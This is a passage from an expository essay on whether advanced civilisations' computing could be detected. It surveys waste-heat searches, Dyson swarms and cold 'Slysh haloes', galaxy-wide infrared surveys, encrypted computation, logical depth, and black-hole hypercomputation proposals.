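Signals can also become harder to notice as technology improves. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, points out that within 50 years human radio went from a few powerful transmitters, broadcasting in all directions, to billions of weak and highly directional devices. He models a civilisation whose technology improves exponentially at a rate α. If we can detect it only while its technical level is between K_min and K_max, the detectable period lasts

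τ = (1/α) ln(K_max/K_min).

Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete, which takes about 20 doublings. If technology doubles every 100 years, the civilisation is detectable for about 2,000 years, but if it doubles every year, the civilisation is detectable for only about 20.

Garrett's model assumes that technology keeps improving and that whatever replaces a detectable technology is invisible to us. Both assumptions could fail over millions of years, because technology must eventually approach the limits of physics, and the final technology might be easy to detect. Garrett also accepts that an automatic beacon could keep transmitting for thousands of years after its builders had moved on. He recommends searching for large, lasting traces such as waste heat.

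### Computing on encrypted data

A small example shows how homomorphic encryption can hide what a machine is calculating. Suppose the owner of two numbers, 2 and 4, wants a stranger to multiply them without learning either one. The owner cubes each number, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which turns 2 into 8 and 4 into 31. The stranger multiplies 8 by 31 to get 248, divides by 33 and sends back the remainder, 17. The owner raises 17 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 8, the product of 2 and 4.

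The secret key is the number 7. Anyone could work it out here by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but nobody has a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer when the number has hundreds of digits. This method, called RSA, handles only multiplication. In 2009 the computer scientist Craig Gentry described the first scheme that allows both addition and multiplication any number of times, which is enough to run any program. His encrypted numbers contain random error that grows with every step, so the machine has to refresh them regularly without decrypting them.

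Encryption hides what a machine is computing better than it hides the fact that it is computing. The owner can also hide the program by encrypting it and having a general-purpose program run it, but a visitor would still see the machine doing long, very regular arithmetic and could measure its speed and memory size.

Today's encrypted computing schemes are typically thousands of times slower than ordinary computing, or worse. Rival civilisations might accept this slowdown to protect their plans from spies, but a singleton that trusted its own machines and had no neighbours would have little reason to.

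### Examining the machine itself

Even unencrypted machinery can be hard to understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, published by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording in 2017, tested this on the 6502, a chip from the home computers and games consoles of the 1970s and 1980s. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that reproduced every transistor and ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated the games as the chip's behaviour and studied the chip with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. They could record every part perfectly and already knew how the chip worked, so they could check whether the methods gave the right answer.

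One method was to disable each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and see what the chip could no longer do. In 1,565 cases nothing changed, and in 1,560 cases none of the games would run. The other 385 transistors were each necessary for one or two of the games. A transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* would do some small general job, such as part of an addition, that the other games could do without, but an investigator might conclude that it was specially responsible for *Donkey Kong*.

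They also compared each transistor's activity with what was on the screen. The activity of some transistors closely matched the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although their function had nothing to do with brightness. A statistical analysis of all the recordings together picked out the chip's clock and the signal that controls reading from and writing to memory. But none of the methods showed how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to the circuits that do arithmetic.

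Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscience can't rely on more data alone, because the methods they tried failed even with complete data on a fairly simple machine. The result is less discouraging for a visitor who already understands computers. Enthusiasts had made the simulation possible by photographing a real chip, tracing its wiring and working out the circuit, which they could do because they knew what transistors and logic gates were. A visitor to a far-future machine might recognise a clock and many repeated parts, and reasonably suspect a computer, without knowing what it was calculating. An astronomer many light years away could not try any of these methods.

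### Can the results give it away?

An outsider could also look for signs of computing in the objects it produces. Complexity alone is a poor guide, because a row of a million 1s is very simple and a list of a million coin tosses is very complicated, but neither takes much computing to produce.

In 1988 Charles Bennett, who had earlier shown that computing can be reversible, proposed a measure called logical depth. An object is deep if producing it from a short description takes a long time. Write the object as a string of bits, x, and let p* be the shortest program that makes a standard computer U print it. If ℓ(p) is the length of a program p and T(p) its running time, the depth of x is

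D_s(x) = min{T(p) : U(p) = x and ℓ(p) ≤ ℓ(p*) + s}.

The allowance s, a small number of bits, lets a fast program count even if a very slow one is slightly shorter. The row of 1s is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. The coin tosses are shallow too, because their shortest program contains the whole list and copies it out. A table of the best move in every chess position could be very deep. A short program could produce it by working through every possible game, but that would take an extremely long time.

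Bennett proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. A deep object on a lifeless planet would therefore be good evidence that something had done a lot of work to make it. A computer need not have done that work, though. DNA may be deep because it is the product of billions of years of natural selection.

No general method can measure depth, because no program can find the shortest description of every object. Even the chess table might turn out to be shallow if somebody found an equally short program that played perfectly and ran quickly. Depth is also weak evidence of what a machine is doing now. A printed copy of the chess table is as deep as the original but computes nothing. A busy computer that erases all its answers may leave nothing deep behind.

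Encryption makes deep objects harder to recognise. If the owner encrypts the chess table with a short key, the result is still deep, because a short program could calculate the table and then encrypt it, but it looks like noise to anyone without the key. If the key is a list of coin tosses as long as the table, the result is random and therefore shallow.

### Where collected starlight can go

*Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) considers three things a civilisation can do with the energy it collects from starlight: store it, beam it away, or re-emit it as heat.

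Ordinary storage fills up quickly. Chemical fuels hold about one electronvolt per atom, so a store made from a Jupiter's mass of hydrogen could hold only about 15 years of the Sun's output. Turning the energy into matter, which Wright suggests could be antimatter, would take much less space, since a billion years of the Sun's output has the mass of only about 22 Earths. A civilisation that could do this could hide a star's energy for a very long time, but nobody knows how to do it efficiently, and the energy couldn't be used for computing while it was stored.

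A civilisation could also send the energy away as a narrow beam of radio waves or laser light. By Wright's formula, a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun could beam away at most about 97 per cent of the Sun's energy. The rest would have to leave as heat, to carry off the entropy that arrived with the sunlight. Beaming helps a transmitter more than a computer, because energy spent on erasing bits has already become heat.

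Large-scale irreversible computing is hard to hide. But a civilisation that computes reversibly may need much less energy, and a dormant one needs hardly any, so either could leave most of its star's light uncollected and the star would look normal.

### Warm and compact, or cold and vast

Astronomers need to know what temperature to look for because it determines which telescopes they need. Objects at 300 K glow most brightly at a wavelength of about 10 microns, and objects at 10 K at about 300 microns.

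Wright favours small, hot machines because they can do more computing with the same mass. They are less efficient, but the much stronger light close to the star more than makes up for this. Once a civilisation has enough panels to capture most of the light, it can use extra material to make the swarm larger and cooler, but doubling the mass increases the rate of computing by only about 20 per cent, and it takes 16 times the mass to double the rate.

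Garrett favours cold machines because they make better use of energy. He proposes looking for "Slysh haloes", named after V. I. Slysh, who argued in 1985 that efficient technology would run cold. A Slysh halo would be a sparse cloud of computers far from a star, at about 5 to 28 K. Around a star like the Sun it would lie about 100 to 3,000 times as far out as the Earth, but around a faint red dwarf it could be as close as a few times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Computers there would need no refrigeration, even for some superconductors. Because the light is weak and cold panels shed little heat, each machine would need a large panel, but one large enough to power the machine would also be large enough to cool it.

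The table compares machines at four temperatures around a star like the Sun. It assumes thin panels that radiate from both sides and computers that work at the Landauer limit.

| Temperature | Distance (Earth–Sun distances) | Panel area for each watt | Bits erased per joule | Bits erased per second per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 0.9 | 0.001 m² | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²³ |
| 30 K | 86 | 11 m² | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
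| 12 K | 540 | 430 m² | 9 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 5 K | 3,100 | 15,000 m² | 2 × 10²² | 1 × 10¹⁸ |

Cooling from 300 K to 5 K raises the number of bits erased per joule sixtyfold, but cuts the number erased by each square metre of panel by a factor of more than 200,000. Wright and Garrett agree on this physics but disagree about whether a civilisation would run short of material or energy first.

Garrett argues that material would not be a serious problem. With film weighing 5 grams per square metre, similar to today's solar sails, a halo at 12 K that used 7 × 10¹⁹ watts would weigh about a fifth as much as the dwarf planet Ceres. Its builders could get the material from comets and other small bodies in the outer system. A halo at the same temperature that captured all the light of a star like the Sun would need about 40 per cent of Jupiter's mass.

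His argument is weaker for the sparse haloes he wants to look for. The halo in this example would use only about one part in five million of the Sun's light, so its builders could hardly be short of energy. If they moved the same film to the Earth's distance from the Sun, it would intercept about a tenth of the Sun's light and could erase roughly 20,000 times as many bits a second. Staying further out wouldn't save energy, because the starlight they didn't collect would escape. The case for running cold is much stronger for a civilisation that already captures nearly all of its star's light or runs on stored fuel. Cold hardware might also have other advantages, such as making quantum computers easier to run.

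Garrett accepts that nobody can settle in advance which shortage matters more. He notes that astronomers have already searched the warm range much more thoroughly, which is a good reason to search the cold one even if Wright's machines are more likely.

### Searching among the stars

The largest recent search for swarms around individual stars is Project Hephaistos. Matías Suazo and colleagues combined visible and infrared measurements of about five million stars to look for ones that gave off more infrared light than expected. In 2024 they reported seven candidates, all apparently red dwarfs.

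Infrared telescopes often can't separate a star from a dusty galaxy behind it. In a survey of five million stars, even a one-in-a-million coincidence would produce about five false candidates. Garrett, who took part in some of the later work, reports that radio and infrared observations suggest background galaxies have contaminated many of the candidates. A few unexplained cases would still be weak evidence for swarms, since the survey was designed to pick out unusual objects.

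Nobody has yet searched systematically for Slysh haloes, but surveys for cold dust have already covered hundreds of nearby stars. Garrett calculates that these surveys could in principle reveal haloes using about 10²⁰ watts, around five million times as much power as humanity uses. He warns that the surveys don't yet rule out such haloes, because the observers weren't looking for them and a halo spread over a large area of sky can be difficult to measure. He plans to reanalyse the data.

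The difficulty would be telling a halo from natural dust. Dust grains emit poorly at wavelengths much longer than their size, so their light fades quickly towards low frequencies. At the low-frequency end of the spectrum, halving the frequency cuts the brightness of a solid panel to a quarter, that of dust between the stars to between an eleventh and a sixteenth, and that of the larger grains around stars to between a sixth and an eighth.

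Garrett suggests several further checks. Clouds of cold gas emit light at particular wavelengths, while panels would not. A halo should also become colder with distance from its star in a predictable way. Most usefully, it should move across the sky with the star, which would rule out a background galaxy. A panel designed to imitate dust could pass as natural on some of these tests, but its motion would be harder to disguise.

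### Searching whole galaxies

A civilisation that had spread through a galaxy could affect the galaxy's total light. In *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) studied 129 nearby galaxies, using measurements at 24 wavelengths from ultraviolet to infrared. They fitted each galaxy with a model of its stars, gas, dust and central black hole. They then added a swarm to the model, which absorbed some of the starlight and gave it back as heat, and checked whether this improved the fit.

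The method was tested by adding artificial swarms at 300 K to the data. In elliptical galaxies, which mostly contain old stars and little dust, it detected half of the swarms that used 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight. In spiral galaxies, where young stars heat a lot of dust, swarms had to use about 20 per cent for the method to detect half of them.

None of the real galaxies showed evidence of a swarm. For 29 elliptical and similar galaxies without a dominant active nucleus (a central black hole surrounded by bright infalling matter), the median upper limit was 0.3 per cent of the starlight. The method can't reliably detect swarms that small, because a detection also requires that adding a swarm to the model improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

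Curtis and colleagues also estimated how common swarms could be. In the tests, they found 112 of the 129 artificial swarms that used a quarter of a galaxy's light. If a fraction f of galaxies had swarms like these, the chance of finding none among 112 would be (1 − f)¹¹². That chance falls below 5 per cent once f exceeds 2.6 per cent, so they concluded that fewer than 2.6 per cent of such galaxies have one. For swarms that use 5 per cent of the light, the limit is 14.6 per cent. Both limits apply to galaxies like those in the sample and to swarms at about room temperature. The method covers only swarms warmer than about 100 K, so it places almost no limit on cold haloes.

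Active nuclei cause the most trouble, because warm dust around a black hole can look much like a swarm. One of the galaxies, M77, has such a nucleus. When the researchers fitted a swarm to the whole galaxy, it appeared to use 18 per cent of the starlight, although this fit was no better than one without a swarm. A real swarm should be spread across the whole galaxy, as the stars are, but when they excluded the centre, the figure fell to 10 per cent, with an uncertainty large enough to include zero.

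A swarm could also be misclassified in existing catalogues. When the researchers added artificial swarms that used half the starlight but left swarms out of the model, the fits to the most massive elliptical galaxies showed about 40 times too much recent star formation. The fits also included active nuclei that weren't there. However, dust reddens the light of hydrogen gas, while a swarm blocks all its colours equally, so a galaxy with a lot of extra infrared light but little reddening would deserve a closer look.

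Earlier searches covered more galaxies in less detail. One examined about 100,000 with an infrared space telescope, but could rule out only swarms using more than roughly 50 to 80 per cent of the starlight. Another recent search of about 20,000 galaxies gives limits of 1.7 to 2.9 per cent, but it left out the dustiest ones and calculated those percentages from the Milky Way's starlight instead of measuring each galaxy's own.

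### Galaxies hidden in cold dust

Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, searched for a much colder kind of galaxy. A "Type III" society uses all the starlight in its galaxy. Lacki argued that building habitats around every star would be a difficult way to do this, because a small number of very bright stars produce most of the light. A swarm of habitats around a red giant might need as much material as the star contains.

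Lacki suggested filling the space between the stars with artificial dust, with each grain acting as a tiny antenna. The grains could also contain microscopic computers and exchange messages. With enough dust, the whole galaxy would become opaque, and its heat would escape only from the outside, at about a degree above the cosmic background radiation. He calls such a galaxy a "blackbox".

The *Planck* space telescope had mapped that background radiation, so it should have recorded blackboxes as bright microwave sources. Lacki checked the telescope's catalogue and found none with the right spectrum. His search would have detected a hidden galaxy like the Milky Way out to about 2.3 billion light years, a region with around three million galaxies. From this and other searches that found nothing, he concluded that Type III societies are so rare that they basically don't exist in the observable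 universe.

That conclusion goes further than the search supports. Three million galaxies are a tiny part of an observable universe with at least a hundred billion, and we see the most distant galaxies in the search as they were about two billion years ago. The result also covers only galaxies that are completely hidden. Curtis and colleagues note that Lacki later considered societies that leave the brightest stars alone and enclose only the fainter ones, which last longer. Such galaxies would still shine, but with unusual colours.

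### What could still be out there

The searches give good evidence that few nearby galaxies contain civilisations running warm, irreversible computers on a quarter or more of the starlight. This matters because even slow settlers could cross a galaxy in about 100 million years. Curtis and colleagues conclude that nearly every galaxy should therefore be either untouched or fully settled. However, a civilisation could settle a whole galaxy without collecting much of its light.

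Smaller projects could be extremely common without anyone noticing. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbour of the Milky Way, using their method to look for us. The astronomer could confidently detect humanity only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light years. A complete swarm around the Sun alone would be about ten times too faint. Sandberg's civilisation that eventually computes with 10¹⁰ watts would be far too faint for any of these searches to detect, even if it owned a whole supercluster.

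### Heat doesn't reveal its purpose

Even a confirmed swarm might not be a computer. Wright treats computing as one of the activities, like farming and manufacturing, that turn all their energy into heat. He finds that the best size and temperature for a swarm depend only slightly on what its owners do with the energy. He considers this good news, because astronomers can search without guessing anyone's motives, but it also means they would learn little about those motives from finding a swarm.

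Temperature gives a rough clue. A structure at 300 K could be a habitat, a factory or a computer, while one at 12 K couldn't support life that needs liquid water. Garrett's argument makes computing a plausible reason to build something so cold, but such a structure could also be a store of frozen material or a very large telescope.

An outsider could at least use waste heat to put an upper limit on the amount of irreversible computing. If astronomers found a halo at 12 K that gave off 7 × 10¹⁹ watts, the Landauer limit would allow it to erase at most about 6 × 10⁴¹ bits a second. The halo might perform many more operations than that if they were reversible, or it might not be computing at all.

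## Could it be something other than computing as we know it?

Estimates of what a civilisation could compute assume machines that do the same kind of work as today's computers, only far more of it. The smallest departure would be a machine that gives the same answers by a different physical process.

### Quantum and analogue machines

A function is Turing-computable if some Turing machine, given as much time and tape as it needs, produces the right output for every input. Quantum computers can't compute any function outside this class, because an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can simulate them. A list of 2ⁿ numbers describes the state of n quantum bits, and each step changes the list by a known rule. The ordinary computer can do the same arithmetic as precisely as necessary, and so work out how often each result will appear. For 300 quantum bits, the list has about 2 × 10⁹⁰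 entries. A Turing machine could still finish the calculation, but a civilisation limited to 10⁸⁵ operations couldn't write out the list even once.

The advantage of quantum computers is speed. The best known quantum method for factoring a very large number needs vastly fewer steps than the best known ordinary one. The gain is smaller for a plain search, but a search through 10⁸⁵ possibilities would still take only about 3 × 10⁴² steps.

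An analogue device works with a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the position of a pointer, while a digital one switches between separate states. The difference became important in the argument over Dyson's 1979 proposal that life could last for ever on a finite supply of energy. In NASA's *Life in the Universe*, the summary of a talk, Dyson described a friendly six-month dispute with Krauss and Starkman, each side trying to prove the other wrong. He later conceded, in Edge's *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, that digital life can't survive for ever, but maintained that analogue life may.

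A digital switch needs a minimum amount of energy to change state, so it stops working when the energy available for each step falls below that. An analogue creature might make smaller and smaller changes as the universe cooled. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* adds that the alarm clocks such a creature needs for hibernation wouldn't necessarily break. Its memory could also keep growing, because entropy has no upper limit when a fixed amount of energy spreads through an ever larger volume, as *Scientific Eschatology* explains.

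But any quantum system confined to a limited space has separate energy levels, like the separate states of a digital switch. For a particle in a box, doubling the width of the box reduces the gaps between levels to a quarter. An analogue creature would therefore have to keep growing as it cooled. In an accelerating universe, the cosmic horizon limits how large and how cold it can get.

Vidal (2011), in *Black Holes*, suggests that analogue computers could save the core of Dyson's argument even if the acceleration continues. This is hard to accept, because heat jitters any pointer whose position stores a value. If a spring holds the pointer, the number of distinguishable positions grows only as the square root of the energy in the spring, so each extra bit quadruples the energy needed. Storing 100 bits in one pointer at room temperature would take roughly half a million years of the Sun's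 output, while a hundred separate switches could hold the same bits with less than 10⁻¹⁶ joules. The jitter would be much smaller at the horizon's temperature but would never disappear, so a finite supply of energy would still allow only a finite memory.

### Questions no Turing machine can answer

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no Turing machine can work out, for every program, whether that program will stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if it ran for ever and run for ever if it stopped. This is impossible, so H can't exist.

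The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that no physical device could, even in principle, compute anything a Turing machine cannot. Wüthrich (2014), in *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer*, separates it from the original Church–Turing thesis, which concerns what anyone could calculate by following an algorithm. The physical thesis depends on what nature allows, so a discovery in physics could refute it.

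One way to compute more than a Turing machine can would be to complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. If the first step took a second and each later step took half as long as the one before, all the steps together would take two seconds. *Hypercomputation*, a survey of such proposals, points out that such acceleration soon conflicts with modern physics. The 145th step would have to be shorter than the Planck time.

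### A computer outside a black hole

Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, describe a design in which the computer runs at its normal speed. It depends on a slowly rotating black hole, which has an outer horizon and an inner one. If m is the mass of the black hole and a is its spin, both expressed as lengths, the horizons have radii

r± = m ± √(m² − a²).

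The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has a mass of about four million Suns, so m, its mass expressed as a length (GM/c²), is about 6 million kilometres. If it spun at half the maximum rate, its outer horizon would be at a radius of about 11 million kilometres and its inner horizon at about 0.8 million.

The computer stays in a stable orbit around a rotating black hole and runs for ever. Its operator falls through the outer horizon on a path that avoids the ring-shaped singularity. From a nearby starting point, the fall to the inner horizon takes minutes by the operator's watch. But light that leaves the computer at any later time, even a trillion years on, can still reach the operator before the inner horizon. When the operator arrives there, the computer's entire endless run is therefore in the operator's past.

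Suppose the operator wants to know whether the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, contain a contradiction. The computer derives one theorem after another and sends a coded signal only if it finds a contradiction. If a signal arrives, the operator works out from its arrival time which theorem the computer had reached, and checks that theorem with a copy of the program in case the signal was stray light. If no genuine signal has arrived by the inner horizon, ZFC has no contradiction. An ordinary computer could never report that there is no contradiction, because at any given moment it might not have searched for long enough.

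With the same arrangement, an operator could find out whether any given program stops, but some functions would still be uncomputable. Etesi and Németi point out that a finite text can describe any design, so there are only as many designs as whole numbers, and there are more functions than that. They also explain that an uncharged black hole that doesn't rotate wouldn't work, because the operator would inevitably hit its singularity before the late signals arrived.

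The civilisation outside would never learn the answer, because the operator can't send a message back through the outer horizon. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) notes that in some other spacetimes the computer could fall in while the observer stayed outside. Its example, anti-de Sitter space, has a negative cosmological constant, but observations of our universe suggest a positive one.

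### What would stop it working

The design needs a computer with unlimited energy and memory that never breaks down. Wüthrich accepts that this is unrealistic but considers it consistent with the known laws of physics. In an accelerating universe, however, any civilisation has only a finite supply of energy. Finite memory alone would defeat the design. A computer with N bits of memory must start to repeat itself within 2ᴺ steps, so a larger ordinary computer could work out in advance whether a signal would ever come. Etesi and Németi concede that the black hole's evaporation could also defeat the design, although a black hole with the mass of four million Suns would take about 10⁸⁷ years to evaporate.

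The signals are a more immediate problem. As the operator approaches the inner horizon, light from outside arrives ever more compressed, which raises its frequency and energy, an effect called blueshift. For the black hole in the example, each extra 14 seconds that the computer runs leaves the operator about a tenth as much time to receive the result. A signal sent more than roughly ten minutes after the operator enters the black hole would have to arrive within the last Planck time before the inner horizon. For a black hole with ten billion times the Sun's mass, the limit would be about three weeks, so someone who stayed outside and waited a month would get more computing done.

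Etesi and Németi foresaw the difficulty with timing. They cite an estimate that a clock with a total running time ΔT can't measure time more accurately than

Δt = (ΔT t_P²)^(1/3),

where t_P is the Planck time. They suggest that the operator could keep resetting the clock for shorter runs and greater accuracy. But once less than the Planck time remains, the error in this formula is longer than the run itself. They accept that the design might fail if no shorter time has any meaning.

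Blueshift could also kill the operator. Etesi and Németi reply that one brief signal carries only a finite amount of energy, which the operator might survive. But Wüthrich notes that light from the operator's home galaxy is compressed too, and would be fatal unless its sources faded quickly enough. Regular messages reporting that the computer had found nothing so far would also be fatal, so the computer has to stay silent unless it finds something. The operator must then know exactly when they have crossed the inner horizon, but nothing there marks the crossing.

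Wüthrich considers several ways to send the signal. The computer could fly away from the black hole to lower the frequency of its light, or drop matter into the hole in a prearranged pattern. He himself proposes using entangled particles, whose measured properties remain correlated however far apart they are. Standard quantum theory rules out sending a message by entanglement alone. Wüthrich questions whether the usual proofs cover this case, but he admits that his protocol is only a possibility.

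The inner horizon may also be unstable, because even a tiny disturbance grows enormously as it nears the horizon. Etesi and Németi cite calculations by the physicist Amos Ori suggesting that a traveller could still get through. In a black hole with the mass of ten million Suns, a million years after the disturbance began, the traveller's body would change in length by less than one part in 10⁵⁵. *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) objects that the design violates cosmic censorship, the conjecture that there can be no regions where the past fails to determine what happens next. According to *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012), a machine based on classical physics can go beyond Turing's limit only in a spacetime with such a region.

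*Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009) is more favourable, holding that none of the issues Etesi and Németi discuss is a real threat to their system. That is hard to defend for any computer with finite energy and memory. Etesi and Németi themselves argue only that the design is consistent with general relativity taken on its own, and leave aside whether anyone could build it, given everything known about our universe. Their work shows that logic alone can't establish the physical Church–Turing thesis, but it gives a civilisation no practical reason to expect to compute anything a Turing machine can't.

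### Wanting something other than computation

A civilisation with excellent computers might still care mainly about something else, such as living bodies, untouched planets, or a stone monument built to outlast the stars. Pursuing these goals can use up resources that would otherwise support an enormous amount of computing. A human body needs about 100 watts, so if farming turned 1 per cent of sunlight into food, the Sun could feed about 4 × 10²² people. At Bostrom's highest estimate of a brain's computing power, room-temperature computers could use the same light to run about 10³⁰ digital minds, roughly thirty million times as many. But that comparison won't persuade people who doubt that a program can be conscious, or who value human bodies and forests for what they are.

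Some would reply that bodies and forests are information processing too. Wolfram's equivalence principle, for example, would count almost any complicated natural process as computation of the most sophisticated kind. In *Future of Science Technology QA November 14 2025 Transcript* (2025), Wolfram allows that we could think of some of the processes he studies as alien intelligence, although we usually wouldn't, because they don't seem like the human kind. But if every physical change is information processing, the description applies equally to a forest and to the car park that replaces it, so it can't explain why anyone would prefer the forest.

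A stronger version of the reply is that people value the pattern of events in a forest, which a computer could reproduce. Suppose an engineer offers to replace a living planet with an exact simulation that uses a thousandth of the energy, and guarantees that the animals' lives will be just as good. A civilisation that valued only the pattern would accept, so one that refused because it wanted real water and trees must value something besides the computation.

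The monument is a clearer case. If an engineer made an atom-for-atom copy, the two stones would go through the same physical changes, so any computation in one would also be in the other. People might still treasure only the stone their ancestors carved, because of its history. A critic could call this sentimental, but that would be a disagreement about what is worth wanting, and the preference still wouldn't be for computing.

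A civilisation that wanted to keep its galaxy wild would need only enough machinery to guard it, so the galaxy could look entirely natural to astronomers.

### Could nature itself be someone's work?

Some writers have gone further and imagined that the activity of advanced civilisations is part of what we call nature. In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal calls such a speculation scientific if there are strong reasons to expect that future observations will support or refute it, philosophical if it extends scientific knowledge to answer a philosophical problem, and fictional otherwise.

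Stanisław Lem's "The New Cosmogony" (1971) is a work of fiction written as a Nobel Prize lecture by an invented scientist, who explains that the laws of physics result from a game between very old civilisations. The players change the laws themselves, so they don't need visible machines. They don't talk to one another, and the expansion of space and the limited speed of light help to keep them apart. The story gives an ingenious explanation of why we haven't detected other civilisations, but Lem offered no evidence for it.

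In the 2016 Nautilus article *Is Physical Law an Alien Intelligence?*, the astrophysicist Caleb Scharf made several related conjectures. One is that advanced life has moved into dark matter, where exploding stars couldn't harm it. Dark matter makes up about 27 per cent of the mass and energy in the universe, and ordinary matter only about 5 per cent. Life could exist there only if dark matter had a complicated structure, and most cosmologists assume that it has none. Another conjecture is that life stores its records in the radiation left over from the big bang. This radiation has about 400 photons in every cubic centimetre and about 10⁸⁹ in the observable universe, enough for a great many backup copies, but Scharf doesn't explain how anyone would retrieve the data.

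Scharf also wondered whether life had caused the expansion of the universe to accelerate about five billion years ago, perhaps to cool its surroundings faster and get rid of waste heat. He recognised that whoever did this might regret it, since acceleration eventually cuts off fresh energy and halts the cooling. These drawbacks make the motive implausible for anyone who planned far ahead. His most extreme suggestion was that the laws of physics might be a form of life.

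Kleitman (2016) wrote a hostile reply to the article, *The Dark Side*, which compared being a director of astrobiology to being the mayor of a ghost town, since nobody has found life elsewhere. In a follow-up for Nautilus, *Will Alien Life Be Recognizable?* (2016), Scharf called his article a musing, not a theory. He compared us to ants that have lived inside the walls of a house for thousands of generations and can't tell that another species built it.

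Scharf suggested looking for mistakes or inconsistencies in nature, such as physical constants that vary from place to place. Astronomers can check this by comparing the light that atoms give off in distant galaxies with light from the same kinds of atom in a laboratory. Even a confirmed variation would be weak evidence of a designer, since some purely natural theories also allow constants to vary. If an engineered law behaved exactly like a natural one, no observation could favour either explanation, and the natural one would be preferable because it assumes less.

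More generally, Vidal points out that astronomers who search only for technology they understand will probably find only civilisations near our own level. But if they search for technology they don't understand, they will struggle to show that anything they find is artificial.

### Retreating into dense matter

The futurist John Smart's "transcension hypothesis" is easier to test. He first presented it to an academic audience in 2010 and restates it in *The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart, 2021). He suggests that advanced intelligence everywhere may be bound to move into "inner space", much as an embryo develops along a set course. According to Vidal's summary, Smart sees a trend towards doing more with less space, time, energy and matter. The trend would end with civilisations living inside black holes, invisible from outside.

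Extreme compactness would almost eliminate signal delays. Light takes about 1,000 seconds to cross a swarm the size of the Earth's orbit, but only about 20 microseconds to travel the width of a black hole with the Sun's mass. However, nobody knows how to compute at such densities.

Vidal adds that there is more to explore at small scales than at large ones. The Planck length is 35 factors of ten smaller than a metre, while the observable universe is about 27 factors of ten larger. But factors of ten don't measure how much there is to find or use. Nobody knows whether there is anything to build with between the scale of the smallest particles physicists have studied and the Planck length.

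Even if dense machines are better, not everybody would necessarily move into them and leave the stars alone. Olson points out that a single dissenting group is enough to start settling the stars, which is a problem for Smart's explanation for the empty sky. Greater efficiency doesn't guarantee lower energy use, either. Vidal notes that humanity has used more and more energy while becoming more efficient.

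Vidal therefore suggests that a civilisation could be compact and still conspicuous. In an X-ray binary, gas flows from an ordinary star onto a very dense companion, such as a black hole, and gives off X-rays as it heats up. He proposes that some known X-ray binaries might be civilisations feeding on their stars. Ordinary gravity and hot gas can produce the same X-rays, so an astronomer would need to find behaviour that these can't explain, such as clear signs that something was regulating the gas flow.

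Smart himself predicts that if civilisations withdraw as they mature, signs of life should disappear from their home planets, and planets with such signs should be rarer in the older, inner part of the galaxy. A large survey of planetary atmospheres could test this. His idea would lose support if living planets were just as common there as elsewhere, but a shortage would support it only weakly, because exploding stars are more frequent in the crowded inner galaxy and might have killed the life on those planets.

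## How far can any of this be predicted?

Some features of the very distant future are easier to predict than the events of the next century. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the example of a traveller who is hard to locate one hour into her journey but will predictably have arrived after five. Similarly, physicists can estimate how cold the sky will be in a trillion years, but nobody can say what people will want in 2300. Claims about far-future computing usually depend on both physics and what civilisations will want.

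### What someone could build

The engineer Eric Drexler uses the term "exploratory engineering" for the study of machines that known physics allows but nobody can yet make. He explains in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) that the work resembles the first stage of ordinary design but aims to find a lower bound on what future technology could do. His example is rocketry. Early in the twentieth century nobody could build a large rocket, but Konstantin Tsiolkovsky could show from known physics that rockets could leave the Earth. His calculations didn't show that two rival superpowers would build them during a cold war.

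Armstrong and Sandberg used this method in their design for settling the reachable universe. They separated the plausible from the possible by assuming that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does. An acorn weighs about a gram and builds a tree that makes more acorns, so they considered a 30-gram self-copying machine reasonable. In case that was too optimistic, they repeated the calculation with a 500-tonne payload, the mass of a probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very conservative assumptions. The launches would then need the Sun's output for about 11,400 years instead of six hours, which is still a short time in the life of a galaxy.

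They thought that the design was most vulnerable to errors about rocket efficiency and dust. A probe must carry enough fuel to stop. If it is travelling at speed v, its exhaust leaves at an effective speed u, and its payload has mass m, its mass at launch must be

M = m exp[(c/u) artanh(v/c)].

The fusion rocket has an exhaust velocity of about 8.4 per cent of the speed of light. To slow a 30-gram payload to rest from 80 per cent of light speed, the probe needs a mass of about 14 tonnes. If fusion supplied half as much usable energy per kilogram, the probe would need a mass of about 3,000 tonnes, and the launches would use as much energy as the Sun emits in about seven weeks.

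At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about 31 probes would have to set out at this speed for one to reach the most distant galaxies. This number grows exponentially with the density of the dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 7 × 10¹⁴. Their slower designs lose fewer than half their probes, and would need at most about a thousand for each galaxy even with ten times the dust. An error in the dust estimate could therefore rule out the faster design without ruling out the project.

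A long plan is more likely to be feasible if its steps have alternatives. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of being feasible, the whole plan has a 35 per cent chance. If each step also has an independent alternative that is just as likely to be feasible, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

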